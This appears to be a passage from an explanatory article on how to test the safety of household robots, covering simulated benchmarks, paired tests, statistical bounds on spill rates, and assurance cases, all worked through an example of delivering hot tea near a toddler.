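Listing the risks helped Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-4o, it cut the number of completed tasks by about a third, and unsafe completions fell from 47% of tasks to 20%. Counting only unsafe completions would miss that the resident gets no more safe deliveries than before.

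IS-Bench also reports the share of conditions the robot met, counting only those that came into force. This share can be high even when the robot completes almost none of its tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, given the exact conditions, met 100% of those that apply before a risky step but completed fewer than 2% of its tasks. Presumably it seldom got as far as a risky step.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, planners using HomeGuard's warnings safely completed 46% of their IS-Bench tasks, and planners using SafeMem's memory safely completed 59%. The set-ups differ too much to rank the two, but even in the best of these results, about two in five tasks were unsafe or unfinished. The simulator also has no residents and includes only changes the robot causes, so the tests don't cover hazards such as a toddler walking in while the robot is pouring.

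### From plans to movements

In both benchmarks, a planner chooses a step and ready-made software performs it. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) instead tested seven models that control a simulated robot's movements directly. The models attempted up to 90 tasks, 50 times each. Fifty of the tasks are set in RoboCasa365's simulated kitchens, and the other 40 are simpler tabletop tasks from the LIBERO set.

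The researchers wrote safety rules in temporal logic for eight kinds of hazard. One rule requires a stable grasp until the robot releases the object. Another forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching anything clean until it has sanitised its gripper. Software turns each rule into an automaton like the Safety Chip's and updates it 20 times per simulated second. After a breach, the software waits for the robot to recover and then starts checking again, so it can count repeated breaches in one run.

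A raw count would favour a robot that does very little, so Huang and colleagues divide by the number of opportunities:

violations per opportunity = V / N,

where N is the number of times that a rule came into force and V is the number of breaches. A robot that stalls beside the kettle never releases a mug, so it has no opportunity to release one badly. The researchers therefore also report *coverage*, the share of a task's rules that came into force at all. A low violation rate with low coverage is weak evidence of safety.

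In the kitchens, each model broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its runs, compared with 3% to 27% on the tabletop tasks. Breaches occurred in 60% of runs on longer kitchen tasks and 12% on single-step tasks. The robots also broke rules in successful runs. When they served food on plates, successful runs had about ten breaches per 100 opportunities, compared with an average of about six for all runs.

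Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable models are often the least safe on complex tasks, but the evidence is weak. It comes from five models tested in the kitchens, and the correlation isn't statistically significant. On the tabletop tasks, the more successful models were clearly safer. The results do support a more modest conclusion, that finishing a task doesn't show that the robot did it safely.

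Like the Safety Chip in VirtualHome, SafeManip's checking software reads its facts directly from the simulator. Its rules also don't cover the tea problem. They require an object to settle after release, and a mug standing upright on the low table meets this requirement, but none of the eight categories covers a child who walks up to it.

### Knowing about a hazard and avoiding it

Results from IS-Bench and another benchmark, AgentSafe, seem to conflict on where robots go wrong. Lu and colleagues conclude from IS-Bench that the main problem is noticing hazards. GPT-4o named only 53% of the hazards when asked about them before planning, but when the prompt listed the safety conditions, it met 91% of those that came into force. AgentSafe has 45 scenarios, 1,350 hazardous tasks and 9,900 instructions. According to Li and colleagues' survey of vision-language-action safety, agents tested on it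 often perceive a hazard but then fail to plan or act safely.

Both can be right, because some precautions are easier to act on than others. If the stove must be off, a planner can add "turn off the stove" to its list of steps. But the robot has to keep a mug from tipping throughout a turn, and a model that can state this precaution may have no control over the robot's wrist.

An experiment in SafeManip suggests that this second gap can be large. Huang and colleagues gave a vision-language-action model a long prompt that explained all eight kinds of hazard and told it to put safety before success. The model's success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, but the share of runs in which it broke a rule fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%. They call the experiment exploratory and suggest that the effect depends on how the prompt fits the model's training. The figures are also hard to reconcile with another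 part of the paper, where what appears to be the same model succeeds in 54.7% of runs and breaks a rule in 35.5%, so the comparison between prompts is more useful than the percentages themselves.

A maker can test separately whether a robot recognizes a hazard and whether it acts safely once it has. Before the robot delivers an item, the maker asks it what could go wrong, then watches what it does. If a toddler is present and the robot doesn't mention her, it may need a better camera or a better model of the scene. If it mentions her but still puts the item on a low table she can reach, it needs a constraint that its planner must satisfy.

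### One changed fact

None of these average scores shows directly whether a robot's behaviour depends on the right facts. If 90 of 100 test scenes contain no child, a robot that always puts the tea on the low table scores 90%, even though it has learned nothing about children.

A *paired test*, like the one with the lamp cord, changes a single fact between two trials. For the tea, that fact could be whether a toddler is present. The robot passes only if it delivers the tea normally when the toddler is absent and keeps it out of reach when she is there. The robot that always uses the low table fails every pair, as does one that always refuses.

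If a robot is right in a share a of the safe cases and a share b of the dangerous ones, the share of pairs in which it gets both right must lie between

a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b.

The HomeGuard paper reports that on another image benchmark, MSSBench, GPT-4o mini flagged 96% of the dangerous scenes but also 84% of the safe ones, while Gemini 3 Pro flagged 86% of the dangerous scenes and 11% of the safe ones. If each dangerous scene had a safe partner, GPT-4o mini would judge both scenes correctly in at most 16% of the pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro would do so in between 75% and 86%.

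Pairs are particularly useful for testing how a robot handles history, because the two cases can look identical. Tsai and colleagues propose a test based on their robot with the paint-stained cloth. The robot always faces the same scene, with a folded dark cloth and a light chair to wipe, but an earlier cleaning may have been checked, been interrupted, or merely been recorded as "complete" in the task record. They would use washable paint and replaceable white fabric, and measure how much paint remains on the cloth and how much reaches the fabric. They would also move the cloth, add a similar one or give the robot another job in between, to see whether it still applies the restriction to the right cloth.

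A robot that decides from the current image alone can't pass this test, but it could still get a high average score over many cleaning tasks if most of the cloths were clean.

The changed fact must also be one the robot can detect. Tsai and colleagues suggest testing how a robot hands over a glass that is cold, warm or dangerously hot. Simulators can represent the temperature, but in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots, the models receive only colour images, depth and the robot's joint positions. If a robot fails such a pair, the cause might be a missing sensor, which is useful to know before retraining it.

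It also makes sense to change details that shouldn't affect the robot's behaviour, such as the colour of the mug. If the robot keeps the tea in the kitchen only when the mug is red, it has probably learned an accidental pattern from its training data.

### Real robots, residents and accident records

Laboratory trials, such as CORE's with a four-legged robot, add real friction, delays and faulty depth readings. But researchers choose the hazards and know which one is coming. They also can't expose a real toddler to boiling tea, so they measure spilled water or the force on a dummy. Tsai and colleagues warn against presenting such measurements as direct evidence about injuries. They also want researchers to count every intervention by a person as a rescue. The robot has failed if an engineer has to catch the mug, even if no water reaches anyone.

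One proposal is a permanent test home where different robots would face the same hazards, with an annual competition. The hazards would come from simulations that start with ordinary tasks, vary facts such as temperature or floor grip, and keep varying the cases that come closest to harm. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't estimate how often a robot fails in ordinary use, because it deliberately collects difficult cases.

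Only trials in occupied homes include the resident's own habits. A resident may leave a walking frame in the hall, take a mug from the robot before it has stopped, or let the dog sleep in its path. A useful trial would record the number of deliveries, who was present, every spill and near miss, and every time a person took over. Figure's trials in 30 homes don't provide this information, because the published result counts only completed chores. Remote operators do some of the work with 1X's and Tau's robots, so a clean record would be partly due to the operators and would be weak evidence of how the robots behave when the connection drops.

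Records of robots in use cover far more deliveries, but they are easy to misread. Suppose 10,000 robots each deliver tea 1,095 times a year, and owners report 50 scalds, or one in about 219,000 deliveries. If owners report only one scald in ten, the real number is 500, or one in 21,900. If all 500 happen in the 5% of homes with a toddler, those homes average one scald a year each, and their risk is 20 times the overall rate.

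A recall or an injury report can reveal a hazard that nobody had considered. An absence of reports is weak evidence that the robots are safe, unless the maker knows how many robots were in use, for which tasks, and how likely owners were to report an accident.

### How many safe deliveries are enough?

Suppose the robot makes 30 deliveries without a spill. If each delivery has the same probability p of a spill and the deliveries are independent, the chance of 30 clean ones is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record this long would happen only 5% of the time. For n deliveries,

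p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. For 30 deliveries, it is about 9.5%. A robot that spills one mug in eleven could still produce this record with a little luck. The bound for SafeMem's ten safe runs of each laboratory task is even higher, at about 26% per task.

| Deliveries without a spill | 95% upper bound on the spill rate | Time at three a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10 days |
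| 300 | 1.0% | 100 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 years and 9 months |
| 32,800 | about 0.009% | 30 years |

A bound of 0.1% still allows about one spill a year. The last row gives the testing needed to show that spills happen less than once in ten years. To show that any event happens less than once in T years, one robot needs to run for about 3T years without the event. If the robot spills once during testing, a bound of 0.1% takes about 4,740 deliveries instead of 3,000.

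A hundred robots could make 3,000 deliveries in ten days, but the formula treats all deliveries as alike, and homes differ. If spills happen mainly in homes with a certain kind of rug, 30 deliveries in one home add little information beyond the first few. It is then better to count homes, and 100 homes without a spill give an upper bound of about 3% on the share of homes with such a problem. Risk can also depend on who is present. If a toddler visits one day in seven, only about 430 of the 3,000 deliveries take place on days when she is there, and the upper bound on the spill rate for those days is 0.7% instead of 0.1%.

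Software updates cause a similar problem, because earlier results come from the old version. If the maker changes the model every month, one home produces about 90 deliveries per version, and the bound never falls below 3.3%. The maker can reuse older results only if it can show that the change doesn't affect them.

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same robot model. Success rose from 18% to 55%, but the overall rate of violations per opportunity hardly changed. Unstable grasps fell from 4.4 to 2.5 per 100 opportunities, while failures to get food or liquid into the right container rose from 3.8 to 8.2. A robot maker that looked only at the overall rate would miss a doubling of the failures that matter most when a robot makes tea.

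### The assurance case

Testing alone would take decades, so makers need to combine it with proofs and filters. They can do so in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated context. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Tsai and colleagues want such a claim to state the outcome to prevent, the evidence and assumptions behind it, who may change or bypass the protection, and how the robot can still recover.

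The main claim in the argument about the tea might be that, in a home that meets the installation conditions, the robot scalds somebody less than once in ten years.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the ways tea could scald someone | Hazard analysis, a survey of the home, questions to the resident | A near miss that no rule covers, a new dog, a toddler who learns to climb |
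| The delivery plan obeys the rules | Model checking with written assumptions | A new rule from the owner, or a false assumption |
| The robot stops in time without spilling | A proof for the filter, measured stopping times | Worn brakes, a different mug, a new floor |
| The robot detects people and knows the tea is hot | Paired tests in similar rooms | A new camera or model, or much darker rooms |
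| Remaining failures are rare enough | Counts of deliveries, by type of home | A scald, or more near misses than expected |

The argument makes the 30-year test unnecessary only if the smaller claims are well supported. Suppose the planner misses a toddler in 1% of deliveries when she is present, and the filter also misses her in 1%. If the two fail independently, both miss her in one delivery out of 10,000. But if they use the same camera, both miss her when she is behind the armchair, and the combined rate could be close to 1%. A filter with its own depth sensor adds more protection than one that rechecks the same image, so the assurance case should state which sensors, maps and models each safeguard depends on.

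Somebody also has to keep the safety argument up to date. The maker knows when it changes the software, but the resident is usually the first to know about changes in the home, such as a new dog. The robot can report new furniture, slower stopping or a child it didn't expect, and the installation agreement can name the person who has to respond. During that person's review, the robot can keep working under narrower rules, such as bringing tea only if it is lukewarm and in a lidded cup.
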